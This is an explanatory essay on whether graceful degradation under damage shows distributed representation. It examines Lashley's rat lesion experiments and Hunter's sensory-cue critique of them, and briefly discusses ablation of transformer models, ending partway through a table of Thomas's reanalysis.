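# Graceful degradation as evidence of distributed representation, from Lashley's rats to transformers

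## What is graceful degradation, and what is it supposed to show?

Graceful degradation is a gradual rather than sudden loss of performance as damage or noise grows. Brains often behave this way, and so do many artificial neural networks. Removing a small part makes the system a little worse, and removing more makes it worse again. Ordinary computer programs mostly do not degrade gracefully. Deleting one line from a payroll program, for example, may well stop it from paying anyone.

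Researchers have long inferred how a system stores what it knows from the way its performance declines smoothly when it is damaged. This practice goes back to the psychologist Karl Lashley, who removed parts of rats' brains in the 1920s. The vision scientist Marr (1982), in *Vision*, mocked Lashley's resulting view of the cortex as "a kind of thinking porridge". The inference became common in the 1980s among connectionists, who modelled the mind with networks of simple, neuron-like units.

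1. Systems that spread their knowledge over many shared elements decline smoothly under damage.
2. This system declines smoothly under damage.
3. So this system spreads its knowledge over many shared elements.

### The missing premise

As it stands, the argument is invalid. It has the form "if p, then q; q; therefore p", which logicians call affirming the consequent. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002) report in *Connectionism and the Mind* that logic students keep confusing this form with *modus ponens*, which is valid, even after seeing the right answers in class. The mistake is easy to make when both premises are true and the conclusion is attractive.

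The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that other kinds of systems do *not* decline smoothly. That premise is about every system whose knowledge is stored in separate places, so damaging one system, however extensively, cannot establish it.

A defender might reply that science seldom runs on valid deductions, and that a smooth curve could still be good evidence. That is fair, but the same premise returns in a weaker form. By Bayes' rule, seeing a smooth curve multiplies the odds that a system is distributed by

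P(smooth | distributed) / P(smooth | not distributed).

Suppose 90% of distributed systems decline smoothly as they are damaged. If only 10% of other systems do, a smooth decline multiplies the odds that a system is distributed by nine. If 80% of other systems do, it multiplies them by only 1.125. Connectionists worked hard to establish that distributed systems decline smoothly, but the strength of the evidence depends just as much on how often other systems do.

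People supposed that it was small largely because they were comparing networks with conventional software. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the standard contrast: a network often keeps working when part of it is gone, because many processors and connections each carry a bit of the load, whereas traditional programs tend to crash over minor imperfections in their code or inputs.

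The contrast is real, but it combines two differences. A conventional program stores each instruction in its own place, and it also runs its instructions in sequence, so later steps need the results of earlier ones. This dependence alone can make the program fragile. If a program has 100 necessary steps and each has a 1% chance of breaking, the whole program works with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a street has 100 lamps, each on its own wire, and 1% of them break, the street gets 1% darker. The street degrades gracefully even though each lamp does one job in one place and nothing is distributed in the connectionist's sense.

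### Damage and the curve

Neuroscientists *lesion* a brain when they remove or silence part of it to see what changes, and modellers use the same word for damaging networks that model brains. Researchers who work on deep networks, the many-layered networks behind current AI systems, call the same operation *ablation*. A *degradation curve* plots performance against the amount of the system removed. Degradation is graceful when the curve declines gradually, without a sudden drop.

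The shape of such a curve depends on which parts the experimenter removes first. Performance is nearly always an average over many test items, so the curve doesn't show how damage affects each one. A score of 75% could mean that the system does somewhat worse on every item, or that it does three quarters of them perfectly and fails the rest.

### Local and distributed representation

A *distributed representation* encodes each item as a pattern over many elements, each of which helps represent many items, whereas a *local representation* gives each item its own element or small set of elements. In *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) built a model of memory that uses distributed representations over a large number of simple units.

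Four units are enough to show the difference. Kutztown University's teaching simulation, *PDP Pattern Associator Model to Illustrate Learning and Graceful Degradation*, codes the sight of a rose as + − − + (plus for an active unit, minus for an inactive one). The table uses that pattern, but the rest of the table is made up for illustration.

| Item | Local | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | + − − − | + − − + |
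| Lemon | − + − − | + + − − |
| Lily | − − + − | − + − + |
| Mint | − − − + | + + + + |

If we destroy the first unit in the local scheme, no unit comes on for a rose, but lemon, lily and mint are unaffected. In the distributed scheme, the surviving units still give four different patterns, so no item is lost. But lily now differs from each of the others at one unit instead of two, so a little noise will cause mistakes that it would not have caused before. If we destroy the second unit as well, rose and lily become identical, while lemon and mint remain distinct.

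So individual items fail differently in the two schemes. But on average the local scheme also declines smoothly, from four items to three, two, one and none in equal steps. With ten thousand items and ten thousand units, the steps would be too small to see, and the curve would look like a straight line.

The stronger connectionist claim was always about individual items. According to Coyne (2023), in *Imperfect patterns*, damage to one part of a network lowers performance uniformly and does not delete any particular stored pattern. This would distinguish a network from the local scheme in the table. But an experimenter has to test for it by examining each item separately, because a curve of average performance doesn't show how the damage affected individual items.

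### Extension, superposition and redundancy

Even connectionists have used "distributed" in several senses. The philosopher Tim van Gelder sorted them out in 1991, and LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains his distinctions. In the weakest sense, a representation is *extended*, meaning only that it uses many units for each item. In a *coarse code*, each unit also responds to a wide range of circumstances, and these ranges overlap, so pooling several imprecise units gives a precise answer. Van Gelder thought neither sense was strong enough and proposed *superposition*, in which the same resources represent two items.

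The version of this that matters most for memory is *superposed storage*, in which a network holds many items in the same connection weights, so each item adds noise to the others. Van Gelder allowed that superposition comes in degrees, since some resources may serve many items and others only a few.

The LibreTexts account attributes damage resistance to extension. If many units represent a concept, losing one is not catastrophic. This is plausible, but it is a problem for the argument because a representation can be extended without sharing units with other representations. The LibreTexts example is the mental image, which its proponents take to occupy a stretch of cortex laid out like the scene. Such an image covers many neurons, but it would be odd to call it distributed in the connectionist's sense. Damage would presumably remove one part of the image and leave the rest intact, like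 tearing a corner off a photograph.

*Redundancy* is a simpler way to get graceful degradation without distributed representation. A system is redundant when several elements can each do the same job, whether or not its representations are distributed. Suppose a system keeps *k* separate copies of every item, each in an element that serves only that item, and damage destroys each element independently with probability *p*. An item survives unless all its copies are destroyed, so the expected share of surviving items is 1 − *p*ᵏ. With one copy of each item, this share falls in a straight line as *p* rises. With three copies, the system on average keeps 87.5% of its items after losing half its elements, and 27% after losing nine tenths.

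Smooth decline may therefore depend on how many elements represent each item. Connectionists wanted to show that different items share elements, which is a separate property.

### Two meanings of the phrase

Cognitive scientists used the phrase "graceful degradation" before neural networks made it famous. In *On Data-Limited and Resource-Limited Processes* (1975), the psychologist Donald Norman and the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow used it to describe how human performance tends to decline gradually under overload instead of collapsing. In their account of attention, mental processes compete for limited resources such as processing effort and memory, and performance depends on how much each process gets.

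Smith (2003), in *Resource Allocation Theory*, reproduces their idealised plot of performance against resources, which looks very much like a degradation curve drawn backwards. Read from right to left, it shows what happens as plentiful resources are taken away. At first performance doesn't change, because the quality of the data limits it and the extra effort wasn't improving it. Then performance falls, levels off for a stretch, and falls again. Below a certain minimum it drops straight to zero. An experimenter who sampled only the sloping part of this early picture of graceful decline would have missed the flat stretches and the sudden drop.

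Marr used the phrase to describe how a system should handle degraded data, not damage to the machine. His *Early Processing of Visual Information* (1976) included graceful degradation among four principles for designing complex symbolic information-processing systems. He restated it in *From Images to Surfaces*, a chapter of *Vision*, saying that wherever possible, degrading the data should still leave the system able to deliver "at least some of the answer". If a vision program can get only a rough two-dimensional description from a drawing, it should be able to compute a rough three-dimensional description from that. Marr was asking for continuity between one stage of processing and the next.

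The term therefore covers two properties. A system's output can be written as *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the input and *w* is the system's parts and connections. Tolerance of poor input means that a modest change in *x* does modest harm to the output. Tolerance of internal damage means the same for a modest change in *w*. Connectionists usually claimed both. Coyne quotes their 1986 manifesto on performance that degrades gracefully "both under degraded input and under damage". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes both to the same parallel processing, and gives the example of a network that would probably still classify a donkey as a donkey from a distorted description.

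A network can have the first property without much of the second. Bechtel and Abrahamsen work through a well-known example by the psychologist James McClelland, a network that stores facts about 27 members of two imaginary gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each gang member has one unit of his own, linked to units for his name, age, education and so on. To find a Jet called George, Bechtel and Abrahamsen entered a description of a divorced Jet in his thirties with a junior-high education. George is in his twenties, and no Jet fits the description exactly. Even so, the units for George and for Jim, who has the same recorded properties, became the most active at 0.31, just ahead of Al's at 0.30.

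This is tolerance of poor input in a network that gives each person a single unit. But removing George's unit would erase George from the network, because his name connects to his other properties only through that unit. Success with bad cues therefore doesn't show how a network would respond to damage. The inference from smooth decline to distributed representation concerns damage, so from here on "graceful degradation" means tolerance of damage unless otherwise noted.

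### Transformers, heuristics and world models

The same inference now comes up for the *transformer*, the design behind most large language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) of a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is called the *residual stream*. *Attention heads* add information from other positions in the text. *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) *neurons* each respond to some pattern in the vector at one position and add their own contribution. A layer therefore turns *x* into *x* + *a* + *m*, where *a* is the sum of its heads' outputs and *m* is the sum of its neurons' outputs. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. To ablate a head, a researcher typically replaces its output with zero or with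 its average value. The other terms already in the sum don't change, but later layers receive a different total and may compute something different from it.

A *heuristic ensemble*, or bag of heuristics, is a collection of many narrow rules, each right on some inputs, whose contributions combine to produce the output. For example, a model trained on written records of chess games to predict the next move might use several rules to judge whether White can castle on the king's side. One rule raises the probability of castling if the king's knight and bishop have both moved. Another lowers it sharply if the king has moved, and a third lowers it if Black's last move gave check. None of these rules fully describes when White can castle, and all three together will give the wrong answer in some positions, but their sum could still be right nearly every time in ordinary games.

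A *world model* is one internal representation of a situation and its rules, used across many inputs. The chess model would have one if it tracked which piece stands on which square, updated that record after every move, and used it to determine whether castling is legal. It would use the same record to evaluate a pawn capture or a bishop's retreat, and it should handle strange positions that never occurred in its training games.

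Whether a model has rules or a board record concerns what it computes, while local and distributed describe how the computation is arranged across its parts, so the two distinctions don't match neatly. A single narrow rule could be spread over hundreds of neurons that also serve other rules, and a board record could give each square a few neurons of its own.

Smooth curves have been used to support opposite conclusions. Connectionists took a smooth curve as a sign that a system's knowledge was spread over shared elements. Some people now take a smooth ablation curve from a transformer as a sign that the model is a collection of separate heuristics, which drop out a few at a time as parts are removed. The older argument is missing the premise that separate elements do not decline smoothly, and the newer one is missing the premise that a single shared representation does not.

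## What did Lashley find when he removed parts of rats' brains?

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists thought of a habit as a fixed path of nerve cells running from the sense organs through the brain to the muscles. They compared this path to the particular wires that connect two telephones. Lashley tested the theory by destroying parts of rats' cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and measuring what the animals could still learn or remember. If a habit depends on one particular path, a small lesion on that path should abolish it, and a large lesion elsewhere should leave it intact.

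In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) reported that a rat lost some of its maze habit whichever part of its cortex was destroyed, and that lesions of equal size caused equal losses wherever they were.

### Mass action and equipotentiality

Lashley had drawn two principles from such results in his 1929 book, *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*. *Mass action* means that the deficit depends on how much cortex a lesion destroys. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* quotes him as saying that the efficiency of a complex function may fall "in proportion to the extent of brain injury". *Equipotentiality* means that any part of an area can perform a given function as well as another.

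Neither principle implies the other. If a machine has 100 identical batteries, runs perfectly on any 60 of them and stops at 59, its batteries are equipotential, but there is no mass action because removing the first 40 changes nothing. There would be mass action without equipotentiality if bigger lesions always did more harm, but a square millimetre of visual cortex mattered twice as much as one of motor cortex.

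In 1930 Lashley called specialisation in the cortex "an indisputable fact" and thought that it came in degrees. In his view, it ranged from parts of vision, where small areas did particular jobs, to the rat's maze habit, in which all parts of the cortex took an equal share. Summaries of Lashley often make equipotentiality sound more universal than this. For example, Liggieri (2026), in *The Influence of "Background Theories"*, describes it as the view that every area of the cortex could do as well as any other in learning and remembering.

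He even thought that one area could be specialised for one task and not for another. Only injury to the rat's primary visual area abolished the habit of choosing the brighter of two alleys. Destroying that area also abolished the maze habit, but so did destroying any other area of equal size. Loss of sight could not explain the effect on the maze habit, because Lashley found it even in rats that had been blind throughout training.

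He also saw two possible explanations for the evidence. The cells specialised for a habit might be scattered widely and evenly through the cortex, or there might be no specialised cells. A few sentences later, though, he concluded that memory must be a property of the total mass of tissue, because how well rats kept a habit learned after an injury also depended on how much working tissue they had left.

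The correlation between lesion size and impairment doesn't show that each cell serves many habits, since specialised cells scattered through the cortex would produce the same correlation. If a habit depends on 1,000 specialised cells spread evenly through the cortex, a lesion of 20% destroys about 200 of them wherever the surgeon makes it, and a lesion of 40% destroys about 400. The result would look like mass action and equipotentiality even though each cell served only one habit.

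### How the experiments worked

Earlier studies had suggested that lesions did little harm until they covered about 15 to 20% of the cortex, but those studies had too few animals to establish whether this threshold was real. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (1933), Lashley and Wiley tested for it using 127 rats with lesions and 60 normal rats.

They operated on at least four rats at a time, tried to give each the same lesion, and later divided them among four mazes with 4, 8, 12 and 16 blind alleys. The shorter mazes were closed-off sections of the longest, so all four had the same plan, with a correct route that alternated between right and left. Nearly all the rats then learned a fifth maze with 8 blind alleys, which made it possible to compare the groups.

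The rats ran for food, five times a day after the first day. Training stopped when a rat made ten runs in a row without an error, or after 150 runs (100 in the fifth maze). Electrical contacts in the floor recorded the errors. The main score was the total number of errors, excluding the first run, when the rat had no reason yet to connect the maze with food.

Lashley and Wiley then cut each brain into thin sections, marked the boundary between damaged and normal cortex, and transferred the outline to a diagram of the brain's surface. This gave the size of the lesion as a percentage of the whole cortex. The person drawing the outline didn't know how well the rat had done.

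The trainers, however, could hardly miss a large lesion. In an earlier *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley (1926) admitted that he had roughly known the size of each lesion while he trained the rats. His only safeguard was that he had badly misjudged five of the lesions, and those rats had behaved as their actual lesions predicted, not as he expected. In the maze experiments, automatic recording at least meant that the trainers did not score the errors themselves.

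Lashley and Wiley discarded a few rats that failed to reach the food after 12 to 18 hours in the maze and became inactive, because such a failure reveals little about the ability to learn. Most of these rats had large lesions, and most failed in the longer mazes. The remaining groups still had lesions of similar average size, so the exclusions probably didn't distort the comparison between mazes much. But they weaken the results as evidence of graceful degradation, because a rat that cannot get through the maze at all is the clearest case of sudden failure.

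### A continuous but accelerating loss

Rats with larger lesions made more errors. The correlation between lesion size and errors was 0.80 in the mazes with 4 and 8 blind alleys, 0.70 in the maze with 12, 0.60 in the maze with 16, and 0.64 in the fifth maze. These are rank correlations, which measure how closely ranking the rats by lesion size matches ranking them by errors. They don't show whether errors rose in a straight line or a curve, or gradually or in a jump, so Lashley and Wiley also averaged the scores of rats with lesions of similar size.

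The table gives their averages for the fifth maze, along with the value of their fitted curve at the middle of each range.

| Cortex destroyed | Average errors | Errors on fitted curve | Average runs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 38 | 27 |
| Under 10% | 53 | 54 | 34 |
| 10–19% | 143 | 109 | 48 |
| 20–29% | 293 | 220 | 65 |
| 30–39% | 449 | 442 | 84 |
| 40–49% | 964 | 888 | 91 |
| 50% or more | 950 | – | 97 |

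There is no sign of a threshold. Even rats that had lost less than a tenth of their cortex made about one and a half times as many errors as normal rats, and the averages rose with every further step up to lesions of 40–49%. The fitted curve is

E = 38.39 e^(0.0698 L),

where E is the number of errors and L is the percentage of cortex destroyed. It predicts 77 errors for a lesion of 10%, 312 for a lesion of 30%, and 1,259 for a lesion of 50%. Errors roughly double with each additional 10% of cortex destroyed.

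The loss is therefore continuous, but it is not proportional to the damage, although Lashley's 1929 wording suggests that it is. On the curve, a 50% lesion causes more than thirty times as many extra errors as a 10% lesion. The curve is uncertain for the largest lesions, because only three rats in the fifth maze had lost half their cortex or more. Those three averaged 950 errors.

Whether the loss accelerates as more cortex is removed depends partly on how it is scored. The number of training runs the same rats took in the same maze rises fairly steadily, then flattens towards the end because training stopped at 100 runs. The psychometrician L. L. Thurstone analysed results from one of Lashley's 1929 mazes and found that learning efficiency varied with the sixth power of the share of cortex left intact, so the first losses reduce efficiency the most. On his formula, a rat that has lost 10%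 of its cortex keeps 53% of its efficiency, one that has lost 30% keeps 12%, and one that has lost half keeps less than 2%.

These measures all suggest a decline without a sudden break, but where the decline is steepest depends on the measure. Lashley and Wiley attached no significance to the exact form of their curve. Interpreting the bend in a degradation curve would first require justifying the choice of score.

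### Individual rats

Rats with lesions of similar size could perform very differently, which the averages don't show. In the maze with 16 blind alleys, rat 126, which had lost 46.5% of its cortex, made 741 errors, while rat 127, which had lost 49.7%, made 12,818. Rats 117 and 118 had each lost 29.4%, yet they made 501 and 7,163 errors in the same maze. In the fifth maze, rat 117 made 38 errors, about as many as a normal rat, and rat 118 made 1,192.

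The five rats with lesions of 40 to 49% averaged about 3,300 errors in the 16-alley maze, but four of them made only between 547 and 1,660. The fifth, rat 127, made far more and pulled up the average. Three of the 34 operated rats trained in that maze made more than half of the group's errors.

Luck can't be the main explanation for this, because operated rats that did badly in their first maze usually did badly in the fifth, with correlations between the two scores of 0.84 to 0.92. Among normal rats, the correlations ran from −0.18 to 0.49. So brain damage produced stable differences between animals. Lesion size accounted for only part of these differences, since its correlation with errors in the fifth maze was between 0.57 and 0.75 in the four groups.

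Lashley and Wiley listed 14 rats that had done far better than others with equally large lesions. They could match almost every one with a rat that had a practically identical lesion and a poor record. They considered three explanations and doubted them all: that the rats' brains differed in anatomy, that some rats had stumbled on a general principle of maze running, and that different rats relied on different parts of the brain. Pickett (1952) reports a related objection from the psychologist Walter Hunter, who argued that Lashley had not shown the maze habit to be independent of the senses.

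It was also unclear what ability the damage had reduced. Lashley had treated maze learning as a measure of intelligence. Gruevska (2022), in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology*, recounts that the Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk doubted that maze scores could support claims about intelligence and repeated the experiments in his own laboratory in 1931. By 1933 Lashley and Wiley claimed only that their mazes reliably measured something common to the learning of different mazes.

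A smooth average can even come from all-or-nothing results in individual animals. One such result is whether a rat managed ten errorless runs in a row in its first maze. Lashley and Wiley's tables give the following totals for the four mazes combined.

| Cortex destroyed | Rats | Used all 150 runs without success |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 18 | 0 (0%) |
| 10–19% | 34 | 8 (24%) |
| 20–29% | 38 | 16 (42%) |
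| 30–39% | 19 | 10 (53%) |
| 40% or more | 18 | 17 (94%) |

The one remaining rat in the bottom row died after 119 runs. The share of rats that failed rises gradually, even though each rat could only pass or fail. The experimenters chose ten errorless runs as the standard, and rats that missed it were often making only two or three errors a run by the end. But the same gradual rise would appear if each rat had a sharp breaking point and those points differed between rats.

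The experiment can't rule this out, because each rat had only one final lesion size. The curve compares different rats and doesn't show what happens to a single brain as it loses more tissue. Researchers can do better with an artificial network, because they can damage the same network to many different degrees and restore it each time.

### Different areas and different tasks

To test equipotentiality, Lashley and Wiley selected rats whose lesions lay almost entirely within one area of the cortex. The group for each area had 11 to 14 rats, with an average lesion of about 16% of the cortex. In the fifth maze, rats averaged 154 errors with lesions in the motor area, 157 with lesions in the visual area, and 173 with lesions in the area for bodily sensation. Rats with lesions in the auditory area averaged only 92, still well above the 33 errors of normal rats.

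The auditory area was also the exception when Lashley and Wiley looked for mass action within each area. The correlation between lesion size and errors was 0.66 in the motor area, 0.58 in the area for bodily sensation and 0.36 in the visual area, but 0.07 in the auditory area. They judged the evidence on exact equipotentiality inconclusive. This seems right even for the three areas with similar averages, because the groups were so small and individual scores varied so much that they could easily have missed a true difference of 50 errors between two areas.

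They also failed to confirm Lashley's 1929 finding that brain damage increased the difficulty of hard mazes proportionally more than that of easy ones. Across his mazes with one, three and eight blind alleys, difficulty had risen in the ratio 1 to 2.2 to 6.5 for normal rats, but 1 to 3.5 to 20.6 for rats with lesions. In the 1933 mazes, errors rose in almost the same ratio for both groups, 1 to 3.0 to 3.9 to 5.5 for normal rats and 1 to 3.7 to 4.2 to 5.6 for rats with lesions.

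Lashley and Wiley thought that the earlier mazes might have differed in kind as well as length, whereas the new ones only repeated the same element. The 1929 experiment also included more rats with very large lesions, and those rats accounted for much of the poor performance in its hardest maze. The 1933 results are therefore evidence against the idea that brain damage does extra harm whenever there is more to learn, but they don't settle whether it does extra harm when a harder task demands something new.

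Some tasks showed no mass action. Lashley and Wiley collected 22 correlations between lesion size and performance from earlier studies. Thirteen were above 0.50, six were below 0.10, and only three were in between. The six low correlations would be hard to explain if mass action were a general property of the rat's cortex.

The correlation between lesion size and performance can be near zero for two different reasons. Lesions of 15 to 50% did not slow rats in learning to work the double platform box, wherever the lesions were, so on this task the rats tolerated damage better than mass action would predict. Pattern vision also showed no correlation with lesion size, but there Lashley had found critical areas, and a small lesion that hits a critical area can do more harm than a large one elsewhere. The same brain can therefore lose one ability gradually, lose another abruptly and keep a third.

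### Learning after damage and remembering despite it

The 1933 curve describes *learning*. The rats lost part of their cortex before they saw the maze, and the experiment measured how well they could learn it with the cortex that remained. When researchers ablate a trained network, they damage it after it has learned. The corresponding experiment on rats measures *retention*. Researchers train the rat, operate on it, and then test whether it still has the habit.

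Lashley and Ball (1929) used this design in a study of the spinal cord. They trained rats in an eight-alley maze, let one group rest for seven days, and retrained it to measure how much the rats forgot without surgery. Then they operated, waited another seven days, and retrained the rats again.

Learning and retention can give opposite results, even for the same task and the same part of the brain. For *The relation of learning and retention to the extent of cerebral lesions* (1924), Lashley destroyed 13 to 40% of the cortex in 14 rats, all at the back of the brain, where the visual areas lie. He then taught them to distinguish a lit alley from a dark one. They averaged 45.6 errors while learning, hardly more than the 41.5 of normal rats, and the correlation between lesion size and errors was only 0.08.

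He also trained 23 normal rats on the same task before destroying up to 31.6% of their cortex in the same region. These rats made 0 to 83 errors relearning it, and the number of errors had a correlation of 0.86 with lesion size. Later work found a correlation of 0.72. Rats with damaged visual areas could thus learn the task as quickly as normal rats, but rats that had already learned it lost the habit when those areas were damaged.

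With mazes the difference is reversed. For the eight-alley maze of 1929, Lashley and Wiley list a correlation of 0.86 between lesion size and errors in learning, but only 0.51 for retention. Squaring these figures suggests that the rats' ranking by lesion size accounts for roughly 74% of the variation in their ranking by learning and 26% in their ranking by retention. In a maze with a single blind alley, the correlation for retention was zero.

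The evidence for a continuous decline doesn't apply to retention either, because every rat in the 1933 experiment learned its mazes after surgery. In 1930 Lashley had written that damage to more than 15% of the cortex, wherever it was, seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze. A simpler maze habit survived lesions of up to 50%. If that is right, a curve of retention against lesion size might well start flat, and for an easy maze it might stay flat for most of its length.

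Lashley measured retention by retraining the rats and counting their errors until they had fully recovered the habit, whereas researchers who ablate part of a network usually test it straight away, without retraining. In his 1930 account, destroying the visual cortex abolished the brightness habit, and the practice needed to restore it was closely proportional to the size of the lesion. If he had tested the rats without retraining, one that would go on to make 20 errors while relearning the habit and one that would make 80 might both have performed at chance.

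## Did Lashley's smooth curve come from many separate cues?

In 1930 the psychologist Walter Hunter explained Lashley's results while keeping the idea that each part of the cortex has its own job. Weidman (1999), in *Neuropsychology and hereditarianism*, recounts that Hunter saw no need for a new theory of the brain because he thought the data fitted the existing reflex theory, in which sensory stimuli set off learned movements.

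### One habit, several senses

A rat that knows a maze can find the next turn by seeing an opening, feeling a wall with its whiskers, smelling the floor, or sensing from its own movements how far it has run. Each of these senses has its own area of cortex. A small lesion damages one area, and the rat makes a few more errors as it relies on its remaining senses. A larger lesion damages two or three areas, so the rat loses more kinds of cue and makes more errors. Errors therefore rise with the size of the lesion even though each area serves a single sense.

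If the senses matter about equally, the location of a lesion makes little difference. A simple model treats the cortex as a ring of four equal areas, one for each sense, and each lesion as an unbroken stretch of the ring starting at a random point. On average, a lesion of 10% touches 1.4 areas, one of 25% touches two, and one of 50% touches three. An experimenter who plotted errors against lesion size would find mass action. Comparing lesions of equal size in different places would also seem to confirm equipotentiality.

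Separate senses can also produce a curve that gets steeper, like the one Lashley and Wiley published in 1933. Suppose that at each junction every intact sense has an independent 50% chance of giving the rat a usable cue, and that the rat guesses when it has none. It then guesses at one junction in 16 with four senses, one in eight with three, one in four with two, and one in two with one, so its errors double with each sense lost. If the rat lost one sense with each further 10% of cortex removed, its errors would grow at roughly the rate Lashley and Wiley found. These numbers are invented, but errors will multiply in this way whenever any one of several independent cues is enough to guide the rat.

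A rat that runs the maze using several senses relies on something like a heuristic ensemble, since each sense guides it well at some junctions and poorly at others. The shape of its degradation curve would not distinguish it from a rat that stored a single memory across its whole cortex.

Other experiments could test Hunter's explanation. If he was right, losing one sense should do little harm to the maze habit, but losing several should do a great deal. Destroying a sense organ should harm the habit about as much as destroying the cortex that serves that sense. Removing a blind rat's visual cortex should make no further difference to its maze running.

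### Rats without sight, smell or whiskers

Early in the twentieth century John B. Watson, who later founded behaviourism, had removed rats' senses one at a time. Some of his rats learned a maze in darkness, and others without eyes. Rats also managed the maze after he destroyed their sense of smell, filled their middle ears with paraffin, or clipped their whiskers. One young male that was blind, had no whiskers and could not smell still learned the maze, although it eliminated its errors more slowly.

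Some of these results may be weaker than they look, because it is hard to be sure that an operation has destroyed a rat's sense of smell. In *Maze Studies with the White Rat*, Carr (1917) used rats that were supposed to be unable to smell, some of which were also supposed to be blind. A colleague examined the tissue of seven and found that the operation had succeeded in three. Only one of the five supposedly blind rats had lost both sight and smell. Carr concluded that nobody could trust the records of such animals without examining their tissue afterwards.

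One reading of Watson's results was that rats run mazes by *kinaesthesis*, the sense of their own movements, with the feeling of each movement triggering the next. There was good evidence that this sense contributed. When experimenters shortened an alley in a familiar maze, rats often ran headlong into the end wall. When they lengthened an alley, rats tended to turn where the junction used to be.

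Hunter argued in 1929 that kinaesthesis alone could not guide a rat through an ordinary maze. A left turn may come before a right turn at one point and before another left turn elsewhere, so the feeling of having turned left doesn't determine what to do next. His tests suggested that rats could solve this problem only if they also had cues arranged in space.

The psychologist Charles Honzik later deprived rats of one or more senses, and his 1936 results fit Hunter's account well. On an elevated maze, which has raised paths instead of walled alleys, rats that had lost only hearing or only smell learned about as well as normal rats. Rats that had lost sight, hearing and smell learned hardly anything. Losing a sense impaired learning more when the rat had fewer other senses to compensate.

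But some of what rats did is hard to explain with a list of learned cues. In *Maze Learning in Rats* (1933), Honzik describes an experiment in which Robert Tryon blocked part of a familiar maze and made rats take a new short cut around it. He also interchanged all the parts of the maze, so that any smells or textures were in the wrong places, and ran the rats in complete darkness. After a slight initial disturbance, they ran as accurately as usual. When Honzik repeated the experiment with blind rats on an elevated maze, they took some short cuts well and others badly.

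Tryon (1939), in *Disproof of Sensory Components*, attacked the theory that a skilled rat follows specific signs, such as sights, sounds, smells and the feel of the walls, each tied by conditioning to a correct movement. His short cuts are a serious problem for that theory if it means a fixed chain of signs, because a rat that relies on such a chain should get lost when several signs disappear. They are less of a problem for Hunter's explanation of the lesion results, which requires only that several senses help the rat and that each has its own area of cortex. A rat that keeps track of its position could use all its senses to do so.

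### Lashley's replies

Hunter and Lashley disagreed about more than rats. Weidman describes the central issue as whether the environment controls behaviour through the senses or the nervous system can control it independently. Hunter ridiculed Lashley's idea of a central memory trace, or *engram*, that unwinds "like some Victrola record" when the experimenter puts the rat in the maze. (A Victrola was a gramophone.)

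Lashley had begun to doubt the reflex account of maze running after seeing rats with injuries to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. These rats moved very differently than before their injuries but found their way just as accurately, even when blind. If the feeling of each movement had triggered the next, changing the movements should have disrupted the habit.

In 1931, Lashley replied to Hunter that blinding a rat harmed the maze habit less than destroying its visual cortex did. If that cortex mattered only because it handled sight, the two losses should have done about equal harm.

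This is a strong reply, but a defender of Hunter could say that a rat with an incomplete lesion of the visual cortex may still receive distorted visual signals, while a rat without eyes receives none. Distorted signals could mislead the animal and do more harm than having no signals at all.

Experiments on blind rats avoid this difficulty. Lashley mentioned such a result in 1930 and published a full experiment on it in 1943. His rats were blind before they learned the maze, so they must have learned it with their other senses. He then removed their visual cortex. The rats had no visual cues to lose and no distorted vision to mislead them, so on Hunter's account they should have kept the habit, but they lost it.

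Goodale and Dale (1981) later made the full comparison in *Radial-maze performance in the rat following lesions of posterior neocortex*. Their radial maze had eight arms leading out from a centre, and an efficient rat would collect food from each arm without going back to one it had emptied. After training, one group of rats had a sham operation, a second lost its eyes, a third lost cortex at the back of the brain (the primary visual area and its neighbours), and a fourth lost both.

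| | Cortex intact | Cortex removed |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes intact | Normal performance (sham operation) | Massive deficit |
| Eyes removed | Slight but significant deficit | Massive deficit |

The bottom row matters most for Hunter, because all these rats were blind, yet those that had also lost the cortex did far worse. The experiment also answers a possible objection to Lashley's design. In animals that have been blind for some time, touch or hearing may take over part of the unused visual cortex, and a lesion would then damage a sense the animal still has. Goodale and Dale's rats could see throughout their training, so there was less opportunity for such a change.

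So the visual cortex contributes more than sight to maze running, but its role may still be specialised. For example, it could help a rat keep track of places whatever senses the rat uses, while other regions contribute to the maze habit in other ways. The removal may also have damaged nearby cortex or the fibres underneath. Supporting equipotentiality would require showing that lesions of the same size elsewhere do the same harm for the same reason, and neither experiment showed this.

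Hunter's account thus fails in its original form, in which each area serves one sense and nothing else. His more general argument survives, because it doesn't require the separate parts of the cortex to contribute different senses. If they contribute different abilities, a larger lesion would still remove more of them.

### Unequal areas

If separate contributions produced Lashley's curve, it should be possible to find cortical areas that matter more than others. Pickett looked for them in 1952 by restricting the cues in a maze, which should make a rat depend more on the areas it still needs, and found that the areas did not matter equally. This may be either because a lesion destroys a sensory discrimination the habit depends on or because it removes some other function of the same area.

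Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, looked for unequal areas in Lashley's own data. He used the 1929 retention scores for Maze III, the eight-alley maze. Lashley's rats had relearned this maze once before surgery and once after, each time following a ten-day break, so Thomas could compare each rat's relearning errors before and after surgery.

Lashley concluded that no lesion under 10% caused a significant loss and that serious losses were rare below 15%. The 15% figure became a rule of thumb. Researchers who ran a replication in 1953 endorsed it, but Thomas points out that their smallest lesion was 17.9%, so the experiment could not have tested it.

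Thomas grouped the rats with smaller lesions first by lesion size and then by location. He was interested in the parieto-occipital cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that earlier experiments had suggested played a special role in maze running.

| Cortex destroyed | Place of the lesion | Rats | Errors after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5–4.9% | Parieto-occipital | 5 | No significant change |
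| 6.1–8.7% | Mainly elsewhere | 5 | Fewer (p = .004) |
| 9.7–11.0% | Parieto-occipital only | 5 | More (p = .008) |
| 11.6–14.9% | Parieto-occipital | 5 | More (p < .016) |
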